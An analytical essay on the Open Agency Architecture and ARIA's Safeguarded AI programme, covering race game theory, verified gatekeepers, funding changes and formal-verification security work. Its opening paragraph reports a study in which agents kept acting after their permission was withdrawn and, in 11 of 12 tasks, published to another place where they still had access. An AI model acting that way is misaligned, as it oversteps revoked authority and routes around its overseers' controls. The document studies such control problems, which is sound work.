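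Operators don't have to rely on a policy to stop when its permission ends, because they can check permission each time it acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied agents whose permission ended while they were working. Without a notice, all five models tested mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models, but fewer by the other two. Checking permission at the moment of action worked better. In 12 software-publishing tasks where approval had been withdrawn, an ordinary service published the agents' work every time, while a service that checked for current approval never did. In 11 of the 12, the agents then published to another place where they still had permission.

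A power grid could use the same method, with switches that reject any command from an expired policy. The switches would stop the old policy from acting after midnight on Sunday, but they wouldn't cancel a thirty-year contract it had signed that afternoon.

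## Whether limited, verified AI could end the period of acute risk

Dalrymple argues that a coalition could use OAA's verified AI to build defences so strong that an uncontrolled AI elsewhere could no longer cause a global catastrophe. That would end the acute risk period. People could then use more powerful AI freely and take their time over harder questions, such as what a good future would be. In his 2022 post as davidad, he calls such a system a stop-gap and says he would prefer an AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent.

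He calls the underlying outlook "AI neorealism". Its political test is that a strategy must leave every member of the coalition better off, judged by the members' actual preferences and assuming they are as well informed as they realistically could be. In *Threat Model*, he says a strategy can pass this test without meeting the traditional standard that safe AI must be "competitive" with unsafe AI, so members might accept a slower or less profitable method. He thinks any strategy that fails the test would need unrealistic political victories.

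### What the defences might be

The clearest candidates are in computer security. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that cyberattacks differ from every other kind of attack because a complete defence is possible in principle. His leading example in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is a formally verified firewall for connections across the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them.

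Biological attacks are harder to stop. Dalrymple suggests protective equipment and buildings with raised air pressure, which keeps contaminated air from leaking in. These are expensive to make, so he imagines a superintelligent AI running a factory that builds other factories, which make the equipment. This would require only a proof that the robots make masks and not, for example, drones, rather than a proof that a particular genetic sequence is harmless.

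This is a good partial answer to the reviewer who doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe, because a factory with one harmless product is much easier to check. But proving the factory safe wouldn't show that the masks end the danger. Suppose each person infected with an engineered virus would normally infect five others, and a mask blocks 70% of the virus in each direction. If everyone wears one, each case leads to 5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 new cases, and the outbreak dies out. If only 60% of people wear one and they mix at random, each case leads to about 2.3 new cases, and the virus keeps spreading.

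Firewalls and masks also do nothing about two of the dangers in *Threat Model*, mass persuasion and the gradual loss of economic control. A coalition would need other defences against those dangers, and such defences are much harder to specify.

### A pivotal act by many parties

AI safety researchers call an action that ends the danger in this way a *pivotal act*. Critics worry about the version in which a single group gets a powerful AI first and uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A group that could do this could also rule everyone else, and rivals who expected this would have a reason to race or to strike first.

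A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post considers OAA the only plan that could produce an AI capable of a true pivotal act, and values the plan because a coalition could carry it out somewhat ethically and democratically. Kolly and Segerie add that the plan addresses deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, which should appeal to more governments.

Dalrymple says that different AI companies are good at different parts of the architecture, so many companies and countries could contribute, as they did to the International Space Station. A project to perfect one system would more naturally resemble the Manhattan Project. He also expects decision-makers to be more willing to join if they know how the coalition will govern the resulting AI, and thinks regulators could defend the rules as both fair and safe.

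The 2024 programme was less open than this suggests. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple wanted a single UK organisation to do the machine-learning work in secret, because success would make AI much easier to misuse. He planned to explore joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing mainly with countries whose citizens the UK exempts from security checks on foreign researchers. These include the US but not China.

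### The game in ARIA's thesis

ARIA's 2024 thesis uses a simple game to examine whether rivals would agree to such a plan. Two players, who could be countries or companies, each choose a safe design or a mainstream one. Players who choose the safe design use very capable AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, a limit that players who choose the mainstream design don't accept.

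For the first *T* years, while the defences are unfinished, the safe design earns only a fraction *α*₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn. After that, it earns the full amount. If *γ* is the present value of £1 that arrives in a year, the safe design keeps a share

*α* = *α*₀(1 − *γ*ᵀ) + *γ*ᵀ

of unconstrained AI's total value. Of that total, 1 − *γ*ᵀ falls within the first *T* years and *γ*ᵀ comes later. The thesis assumes that a successful programme would lead to *T* = 10 years and *α*₀ = 16.9%. It takes *γ* = 1/1.0533 from a US interest rate of 5.33%. Then *γ*¹⁰ is about 0.595, and

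*α* ≈ 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66.

The other assumptions are:

- Winning the race with a mainstream design is worth 1 if there is no accident, and losing to one is worth 0.1. An accident leaves both players with 0.
- A mainstream design has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and a safe design has a 0.6% chance.
- If both players make the same choice, each has an equal chance of winning. A safe design beats a mainstream one only 5% of the time.
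- If a safe design wins, the loser gets at least 99% as much as the winner.

These give the following payoffs:

| One player's choice | The other's choice | Calculation | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.994 × (0.663 + 0.657)/2 | 0.66 |
| Mainstream | Safe | 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 | 0.51 |
| Safe | Mainstream | 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 | 0.08 |
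| Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.5 × (1 + 0.1)/2 | 0.28 |

If both players are safe, neither wants to switch, because switching alone would reduce their payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. If both are racing with mainstream designs, neither wants to switch either, because switching alone would reduce their payoff from 0.28 to 0.08. Both outcomes are therefore *Nash equilibria*, meaning no player can gain by changing their choice alone. Game theorists call this a *Stag Hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both players prefer joint safety, but each will choose safety only if they expect the other to do the same.

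Joint safety depends heavily on the sharing rule. If a safe winner left the loser with only 10% as much, two safe players would expect 0.36 each, while a player who raced while the other stayed safe would expect 0.48, so each would have a reason to race. With the thesis's other numbers, joint safety requires the loser to get at least about half as much as the winner. The multilateral form of the plan therefore gives the players a reason to cooperate, and also makes the plan fairer.

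The thesis also explains how a research programme could change the players' incentives by changing their beliefs. It supposes that people in 2024 expected the safe route to take 30 years and yield 3% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. On those figures, joint safety is worth 0.23 and a race 0.28, so both players would rather race. If a successful demonstration persuaded them that the safe route would take 13 years and yield 6%, joint safety would be worth 0.53 and racing alone 0.50, which would give them a very small incentive to cooperate.

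### How likely an accident has to be

Dalrymple assumed the 50% chance of an accident, rather than forecasting it, because for someone who knows nothing about the true probability, this figure can be wrong by at most 50 percentage points and any other could be wrong by more. But decision-makers will have some evidence and will form their own estimates.

Let *a* be the chance that a mainstream design causes an accident. Racing against a safe player is worth about 0.95(1 − *a*) + 0.03, and joint safety is still worth 0.66. The two are equal when *a* is about 34%. Below that, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint safety to both racing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation is no longer stable. The last column of the table shows how confident a player has to be that the other will choose safety before it is worth choosing safety too.

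| Chance of an accident | Racing against a safe player | Being safe against a racer | Both racing | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.44 | No confidence is enough |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 95% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | None |

Only above about 93% does a player do better by being safe even when the other races.

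*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Building them can be a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side gains by having them whatever the other does, while deciding whether to use them can be a Stag Hunt, because both sides are best off if neither does. In a comment on the post, its author adds that when the risk of catastrophe is very low and winning matters more than losing, both sides may prefer a race to a mutual pause. With ARIA's numbers, this isn't possible even without accidents, because losing is so bad that a race is worth only 0.55. It would become possible if the loser kept more than about 31% of the winner's value.

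Patience also strongly affects whether joint safety is stable. Besides a discount rate of 5.33% a year, the thesis includes one of 1% for people who care about the distant future. At 1%, joint safety is stable if the chance of an accident is above about 9%. At discount rates above about 9.5%, it isn't stable even when that chance is 50%. Investors in risky companies often expect higher returns than that, so a private developer may defect where a patient government would cooperate.

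Dalrymple's estimate of the risk has fallen below the lower of those accident thresholds. In 2026 he told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, that it was 5–8%, which he still considers unacceptable, and in July he told The Cognitive Revolution that it was under 5%. His estimate isn't quite the same as *a*, since it presumably allows for people's efforts to avoid a catastrophe. But if both players believed that *a* was 8%, they would race under ARIA's model.

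He gives much the same explanation. He says coordination would be very easy if everyone really believed the risk was 50% or more, but the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. In the model, coordination at 50% risk is harder than he suggests, because racing is still an equilibrium and each player needs to be at least 57% sure that the other won't race.

The players could also plan for the worst case, as OAA's planners do. If they agree only that *a* lies between 5% and 50%, a cautious player values racing against a safe rival at 0.51 and joint safety at 0.66, so cooperation is stable. This requires leaders to plan for the worst accident rate they can't rule out, even while their rivals and investors tell them that 5% is more realistic.

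### Trust, defectors and coalitions

Dalrymple's thesis offers a partial answer to the problem of trust. It describes a global system in which countries and companies check proof certificates from each other's AI systems to confirm that the systems follow internationally agreed rules. A certificate could show that a particular system complies, but it couldn't rule out that its owner was running another one in an undeclared data centre, so an agreement would also need inspections or some way of tracking chips.

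Trust is harder to establish when there are more players. Suppose a player faces ten others, any one of whom can spoil the agreement by defecting, and the payoffs stay the same. If the others decide independently, the player has to be about 95% sure that each will comply to be 57% sure that all ten will.

A choice between two designs also leaves out gradual cheating. Amadori points out in *The Three Filters* that cutting corners a little more can be rational at every step, because one shortcut probably won't decide whether there is a catastrophe. Suppose each shortcut adds about one percentage point to the chance of an accident but is still worth taking, because it gives whoever takes it 3% more at the rival's expense. If both sides take 20 each, their gains cancel out and the chance of an accident rises to about a third. Amadori expects developers to stop somewhere, but sees no reason to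 think they will stop at a reasonable level of risk. Certificates could help if they set a fixed limit that everyone can check.

A coalition may not need everyone to join, though. ARIA's model gives a safe player only a 5% chance of beating a racer. If a coalition had enough of the world's computing power to raise that chance above about 37%, being safe would be worth more to it than racing, even against a rival who raced, so it would not need to trust its rivals. It could get this advantage by controlling something they need.

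For advanced chips, that was the manufacturing equipment made by the Dutch company ASML. Dalrymple says the case for everyone slowing down collapsed after Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that China had a huge project to overcome its dependence on ASML. He thinks it hardly matters whether the project succeeds, because China's leaders have less reason to accept limits now if they have good reason to expect success. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, was somewhat more optimistic about cooperation with China. His optimism is compatible with ARIA's model only if both governments consider an accident quite likely.

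### The cost of waiting

Kolly and Segerie warn that the plan has a high "alignment tax", the extra burden of making AI safe. The major AI companies would have to agree to stop building ever larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation needs a lot of computing. The reviewer who doubted the robot factory also doubts that accepting this burden is politically feasible, even if the technology works.

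The sacrifice lasts much longer in the thesis, where *α*₀ = 16.9% means the players give up 83% of unconstrained AI's annual value for ten years. If that value were £1 trillion, they would give up £831bn a year. Dalrymple sets an even lower minimum share and says cooperation could work if the safe route takes less than 15 years and earns more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime.

The reply is that the loss ends once the defences are good enough. At an interest rate of 5.33%, about half the total value comes after the first 13 years, so joint safety would be stable for about 13 years even if the safe design earned nothing. If it earned 5%, the limit would be about 14 years, and if it earned 16.9%, about 17 years. The time it takes to build the defences therefore matters much more than what AI earns in the meantime.

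According to The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple estimates that 5–12% of GDP could eventually depend on work for which a contained AI can prove it has found the one correct solution. If unconstrained AI would double GDP, this would be 5–12% of the value it would add, and joint safety would be stable for about 14 to 16 years. But the income may come too late, since it has to arrive while the coalition is still waiting.

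This calculation also assumes that the defences arrive on schedule and that everyone believes they will. Suppose a coalition expects to finish in ten years, but ten years later it still expects to need ten more. A player who believes the new date faces the same wait as at the start and still has a reason to cooperate, but one who no longer believes such dates may expect to wait another 30 years, and would then rather race.

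The loss also falls unevenly. A company with large debts may not survive ten years on a sixth of the income it expected, whatever it would earn afterwards. A government could support it, but the model doesn't include such transfers. Patients who need a drug that unconstrained AI would have discovered in the third year can't wait until the tenth.

### Needing powerful AI first

Kolly and Segerie doubt that people can finish the plan without near-human-level AI. They think an AI able to write the world model would already be more than capable of publishing papers at a leading machine-learning conference. They treat the ability to publish there as the threshold for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If they are right, the coalition would need its agreement before the defences existed, when its members would be most tempted to break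 it.

The plan's proponents reply that AI that is nearly general but not yet too dangerous could do much of the modelling. They also argue that the plan wouldn't itself start a race if it failed, and that it would leave behind useful science and some practice in international cooperation. These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't solve the problem of dangerous systems arriving first.

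Kolly and Segerie's roadmap has AI companies committing to the plan in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028. An international consortium would follow by 2029, early enough that people who want fast progress wouldn't see it as a slowdown. About two years after the post, a reviewer found international coordination an even bigger obstacle than expected and thought the plan probably wouldn't be ready in time.

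### Fifteen years, as seen from late 2026

When Dalrymple wrote the 2022 post, he expected the technical work to take 5 to 10 years, finishing between 2027 and 2032. Many people thought this was far too optimistic. Conor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, expected it to take 30 to 60 years. Dalrymple now says the method would have had to be ready by 2026 to stop anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He told Vals that AI systems had been improving their own training data since 2024 and were beginning to improve their own algorithms. On Kolly and Segerie's account, the most dangerous stage has therefore already begun.

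If the players had committed themselves when the first thesis appeared in 2024, the ten-year version would end in 2034 and the 15-year version in 2039. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, the coalition would have to leave such AI mostly unused for four to nine years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which would leave enough time even for the 15-year version. But the players haven't committed themselves, and each year of delay makes both end dates a year later.

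Governments are discussing AI, but not an agreement this demanding. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). An incident channel could build some of the trust that cooperation in a Stag Hunt requires, but it doesn't commit either country to using only verified AI. Ammann had already written in May that timely international agreement on ARIA's workflow had become less likely.

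Dalrymple now thinks governments are more likely to agree on preventing misuse, for instance by restricting public access to dangerous capabilities. He has also changed his mind about who should form the coalition. He expects both rogue AI systems and many well-aligned ones, and wants a coalition of 5 to 31 centres of power, run by aligned AI, to defend the world. The centres would have different trained networks and instructions, so a flaw in one would be less likely to affect them all. Formal methods would let them prove things to each other. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Ammann also discusses coalitions of humans and AI systems, and computer systems that favour defenders.

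This plan doesn't need every country to slow down, but it relies on AI systems being trustworthy, and OAA was designed to avoid relying on that. Dalrymple is optimistic because he thinks good AI systems have similar values and can cooperate, while each rogue system has different goals. If he is wrong about the good systems' values, proofs will only partly help. One AI system could prove to another that a firewall it wrote is secure, but the proof wouldn't show how the system will use the computers behind the firewall.

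## How the 2022 sketch became the Safeguarded AI programme

The programme that grew out of OAA no longer looks much like it, mainly because hopes of international agreement faded and general-purpose AI improved faster than Dalrymple expected. In 2022 he imagined a coalition using verified AI to defend the world. By December 2026, the £59m British programme was recruiting teams to write provably secure software.

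### The 2023 roadmap

Kolly and Segerie included a roadmap in their April 2023 explanation of the plan, in an appendix that Dalrymple largely wrote. It assumed that everything would go as fast as possible and had four stages:

1. *Early research (third quarter of 2023).* Small projects would work out the mathematics of the world model and train language models to write formal models and guide proof tools. Researchers would also build the toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" and then apply the same methods to smart electricity grids.
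2. *First industry projects (fourth quarter of 2023).* AI companies would take on pieces of the work that needed a lot of computing power.
3. *Commitments (late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028).* The companies would jointly agree to invest more in OAA. To get there, the plan's supporters would need a manifesto signed by famous researchers, introductions to chief executives and a worked-out bargaining mechanism.
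4. *An international consortium (by 2029).* It would build the full system.

The first two stages were supposed to take six months. The roadmap listed work on the common modelling language as a set of internship topics, but ARIA later divided that work among 22 research projects, and it was still unfinished in May 2026.

### Two attempts outside ARIA

The AI Objectives Institute, which works on using AI for collective decisions, tried to start with something much smaller. In May 2023, Turan and colleagues divided a minimal version of OAA into nine projects. In its simplest form, the world model was a council of experts who wrote down what they expected each option to lead to. A language model would translate a decision from plain English into code that an optimiser could use. For a town with a budget *b* and a list of proposals, for example, the code would allow any spending plan *f* with

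*f*(*i*) ≥ 0 for every proposal *i*, and Σ *f*(*i*) ≤ *b*.

Residents would say which features of the result they cared about, such as fairness between districts, and use sliders to weight them. A bargaining program would then choose a plan. For recurring decisions, such as yearly funding rounds, the group also wanted to test an existing method for training policies with a proof.

Dalrymple had already written the two-party bargaining code. He had also spent a few days with three colleagues on splitting continuous quantities into a manageable number of states, with promising results when there were few quantities. About two years later, either Kolly or Segerie reviewed the plan's progress and thought the institute had tried something at some point, but knew of nothing public.

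The Gaia Network was a looser alternative to OAA. Its designers objected that OAA runs all of civilisation through one gigantic loop of modelling and action, and they proposed many small loops instead. For example, software responsible for one plot of land would observe it, update its own model, recommend what to do and share what it learned with its neighbours. Rival models of the same thing could coexist, and users would choose whichever predicted best.

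In the first half of 2023, the designers demonstrated this with farming and conservation projects in Colombia, combining the projects' own reports with satellite data to assess the health of the land. That December, they still lacked the money to turn the demonstration into a product. The demonstration was closer to a working system than anything OAA had at the time. But it used ordinary probabilities and required no formal specification or proof, so it couldn't show whether OAA's guarantees were feasible.

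### The gatekeeper and its three Technical Areas

Dalrymple became a programme director at ARIA in 2023 and published the first version of his thesis in February 2024. The next month, he added a note to the post he had written as davidad, calling it "largely outdated". He stopped using OAA as a proper name, although he considered the new programme an open agency architecture.

ARIA gave the programme £59m over four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). One example application was the electricity grid, which ARIA says cost £7bn to balance in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

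The thesis replaced the grand architecture with a *gatekeeper*, a workflow that lets an AI system act only after a checker has confirmed a proof that it will stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted to build it from several adapted copies of a frontier model. Some would help people write the world model and the specification, and others would search for proofs. Training would turn another copy into a network that is easier to verify, which would do the actual work.

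He divided the programme into three Technical Areas, each meant to refute a common objection:

- *TA1, Scaffolding.* The objection was that nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world. TA1 would build a modelling language and tools that experts without mathematical training could use.
- *TA2, Machine Learning.* Even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it might be uncompetitive. TA2 would train a controller in simulation that had a guarantee and still outperformed controllers without one.
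- *TA3, Applications.* Even if such systems worked, people might not use them. TA3 would get an organisation to run one in production.

Dalrymple thought success in any one of these would make the programme valuable, and success in all three would show a viable path to safe transformative AI.

He revised the thesis later in 2024 after inviting public feedback. He moved application teams from last to second in the funding order so that the people who would use the tools could influence their design. He also moved the work on collective decisions from TA2 to TA1, where several academic groups could do it openly.

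Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, became the programme's scientific director. The reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post treated that paper as the roadmap's manifesto and considered stage three almost complete. This seems generous, because stage three was supposed to end with commitments from AI companies, and a government grant and Bengio's appointment are not such commitments. Overall, the reviewer judged the plan to be on track politically but not technically.

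### The prototype that never came

The reviewer counted one first-stage project, the common modelling language, as under way, and thought another, teaching language models to write formal models, was no longer worth much effort. Nobody had trained a language model to guide the proof tools or built an infra-Bayesian Super Mario, two other first-stage projects.

The reviewer argued that if the game was simple to build, someone should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, people deserved to know that the plan was harder than it sounded. A working example would also have helped newcomers, which matters for a plan that is supposed to be democratic. Without prototypes, the reviewer was reluctant to recommend more "safe by design" approaches to policymakers.

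One commenter guessed that the game meant running the whole gatekeeper workflow inside a video game, and thought ARIA was skipping that step to go straight to physical systems. In an update, the commenter reported that ARIA had requested the video game workflow in a new funding call. Such a demonstration would have answered much of the criticism, but ARIA had only requested it.

Dalrymple had a reason to begin with theory, since a system built around one kind of model might never extend to the others. This is a good argument against turning a toy system into the final product, but a much weaker one against building a toy system that could have been thrown away afterwards.

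Researchers have since built some of the components separately, such as Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent for choosing between slot machines, but no public prototype connects them. A small one would be useful because one OAA component's output can cause problems for another. For example, a range of probabilities wide enough to satisfy every expert may leave the bargaining solver with no policies to choose from. Testing each component on its own won't reveal how often that happens.

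### The cancelled £18m

TA2 was the part of the programme that would have joined models, policies and proofs. ARIA first paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then planned to give the whole research agenda to one non-profit organisation, with an £18m grant. The grant had a deadline of 1 October 2025 and was nearly a third of the programme's budget.

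Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. According to his account to ARIA, the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA published his explanation on 28 November.

His reason was the speed of AI progress. Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same thing. He now expected that many of the abilities TA2 was supposed to develop would arrive soon anyway, so a dedicated team would add much less.

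This reason is stronger for some parts of TA2 than for others. TA2's four objectives were to help people write formal models, reason coherently about those models, prove that plans are safe, and train policies that can be verified. The first has gone much as Dalrymple predicted. Specula's agents, for instance, write accurate formal models of real software without special training. Proof search has also improved a great deal.

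Dalrymple said "many" of the capabilities would arrive by default, and the last objective, policy training, looks like the most likely exception. A more capable general-purpose model doesn't give anyone a controller that is easier to analyse, and the verification tools for learned controllers still work mostly on small networks. Better AI may help researchers invent new training methods, but someone still has to do that work.

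ARIA moved the £18m into TA1 and widened the purpose of its tools. The tools would now cover software, computer hardware, teams of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge, as well as controllers for physical systems. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their next models, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. Models trained this way would make the tools more useful.

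### New leaders and a new thesis

Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme on verified software, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. That spring, after almost three years, Dalrymple handed Safeguarded AI to Nora Ammann, who had helped to shape it from the start. ARIA (2026) presents the handover as normal practice, because it limits directors' terms so that they cut what isn't working, and it wants its programmes to outlive their founders.

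Ammann published a new thesis in May 2026 and explained that the changes were made because of the pace of AI, which had already led to the end of the machine-learning award, and because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The 2024 programme was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Ammann chose to concentrate on making society harder to damage, which one country or company can begin without waiting for the others.

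The Technical Areas also changed. TA1 is now called Tooling, and TA2 is now Applications, which used to be TA3. By May, ARIA had committed all of TA1's funding but still had some left for applications. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The table compares the three versions. The last column gives the position in the 2026 thesis relative to the 2022 proposal.

| Component | 2022 proposal | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis | Outcome |
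|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Enough of the world to help end the acute risk period | The parts of the world that matter for a given application | Models of particular systems, in a common language, with software first | Narrowed |
| Safety rules | Features that make humanity's survival very likely if all stay near zero | A limit on the probability of harm in a given application | Requirements for a given system, including limits on harm | Narrowed |
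| Bargaining | A solver picks a policy, and stakeholders decide whether to deploy it | Social scientists develop bargaining methods and ways to approve deployments | An open research question about combining preferences | Moved to research |
| Policy training | Reinforcement learning inside the world model | An £18m project to turn frontier models into verifiable policies | No dedicated project | Dropped |
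| Proof | A verified checker, which AI can speed up but not mislead | Certificates that a verified checker confirms, or weaker statistical evidence | Certificates and software proofs that a small trusted checker confirms | Kept |
| Time limits | Every policy expires | Guarantees cover a finite period | No general requirement | Dropped |
| Strategic aim | End the acute risk period | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, while defences are built | A more resilient society, without waiting for agreement | Narrowed |

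ARIA dropped the project to develop general methods for training policies, but Ammann says some application teams may still build controllers. A verified firewall doesn't need a time limit because it has no goals that could lead it to entrench itself, and its owners will want it to keep working for years.

### A sensible response or an abandoned plan

There is a good case that ARIA simply reacted well to events. It would have been wasteful to spend £18m over two years on abilities that AI companies were about to release anyway. AI-assisted proof has progressed more than any other component of OAA, and ARIA is putting more money into it under the new thesis. Secure software is also useful whether or not governments reach an agreement. In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple added that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries, which matters if AI may transform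 society within a few years.

But OAA was a plan for getting a very capable AI to act safely in the world, and the programme has dropped most of the parts that served that purpose. A proof that a firewall blocks intruders doesn't show whether people can write a sufficient list of safety rules for an AI that runs a country's infrastructure, or choose its policy fairly. The 2024 version of the programme would at least have tested a small version of the plan, with a trained controller, a model of its surroundings and a certificate. The current version could meet all its cybersecurity targets without testing OAA's main hypotheses.

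The reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post had suggested that the plan might still be useful in a reduced form, which would drop formal verification and build AI from readable parts with ordinary software engineering. ARIA has done nearly the reverse, keeping formal verification and setting aside much of the rest. That may well be the best use of the money in 2026, but it is a different plan. If the cybersecurity work succeeds, it will be evidence for AI-assisted proof and not for OAA as a whole.

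### Tools for fleets of agents

Ammann expects AI agents, not people, to be the heaviest users of the new tools. Existing proof software is mostly designed for one person working on one file at a time. ARIA wants a shared database in which saving a theorem and checking its proof are the same operation, so that false theorems are rejected. Every agent can then rely on the stored theorems, as long as the checker and its basic assumptions are sound.

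Suppose a hundred agents are trying to prove that a firewall never lets through a packet its rules forbid. Each works on its own copy and tries a different route. When one proves a useful intermediate step, the others can build on it immediately without trusting the agent that found it. The database also keeps dead ends and counterexamples so the agents don't have to rediscover them. When someone edits the firewall, only the parts of the proof that depend on the edit need rechecking.

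Ammann hopes that a small human team could steer a much larger fleet this way. ARIA plans to release the tools as open source. The programme has not yet met its performance goals. Some of the theory projects continue, but ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven as closed, including Kosoy's on learning theory. A closed project may simply have finished.

### Blue teams, a red team and eight-week cycles

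On 20 May 2026, ARIA offered £20m for verified security software. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5m to £3.5m each to build software and prove that it is secure. One independent "red team" would get £2m to £3m to try to break the software.

The call begins with what AI can already do for attackers. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and patch bugs. But Ammann (2026) points out in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that defenders also have to install each patch, often on old systems that can't easily be switched off, and that each patch fixes only one flaw. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws.

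Formal verification used to be far too slow for this. The seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that pace, a blue team of four would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. To verify something as large as seL4 in that time, the team would have to work almost 60 times as fast.

AI makes this more plausible than it sounds. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which off-the-shelf language models had to write a program and a proof that it met its specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. In a more realistic example from Ammann's letter, a team used general-purpose AI to write a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns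 the original. That requirement is unusually easy to state, though, and it is much harder to write down everything that a secure remote-access system must never do.

Each cycle lasts eight weeks. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, while the red team watches. The red team then attacks it for a week and reports what it tried. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. The new target will usually be more ambitious if the component withstood the attack. The short cycles let ARIA adjust its targets as AI improves, instead of guessing in 2026 what will be possible at the end of 2027.

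One of ARIA's example targets involves WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections. The blue team would build the software that decides which devices may find and reach each other, and prove that only authorised devices can do so, even when someone adds a device, changes its keys or withdraws its access. For example, an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop should not be able to use old settings to connect after the company has cut the laptop off.

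The proof would assume that the encrypted connection works and that whoever issues identities gave them to the right people. If a criminal persuades the help desk to register a new laptop, the software will let the criminal in even though the proof holds. ARIA excludes such tricks from its definition of pure cyberattacks, along with misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware. It estimates that pure cyberattacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect software would therefore leave most of the cost, although defenders could then concentrate on the remaining attacks.

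The red team can look for gaps in the specifications and assumptions, which is an improvement on checking proofs alone. ARIA can also learn from this where specifications tend to fail. But the red team has only one week and may have to attack up to five systems. If it finds nothing, that will be only modest evidence that a component would withstand an attack by a determined government. ARIA requires blue teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so other people can keep looking for gaps.

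Projects were due to run from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027, long enough for seven or eight cycles. On that schedule, the first round of attacks should have taken place in October 2026. ARIA allows up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, so seven cycles could use £1.4m, around half of a typical grant.

No results were public by early December, and ARIA had not yet announced the first teams. The competition for the red team had closed, but blue teams could still apply. Their applications were reviewed every quarter, with no promise of an award in any round. A team that starts in January 2027 would have time for five full cycles before the programme ends.
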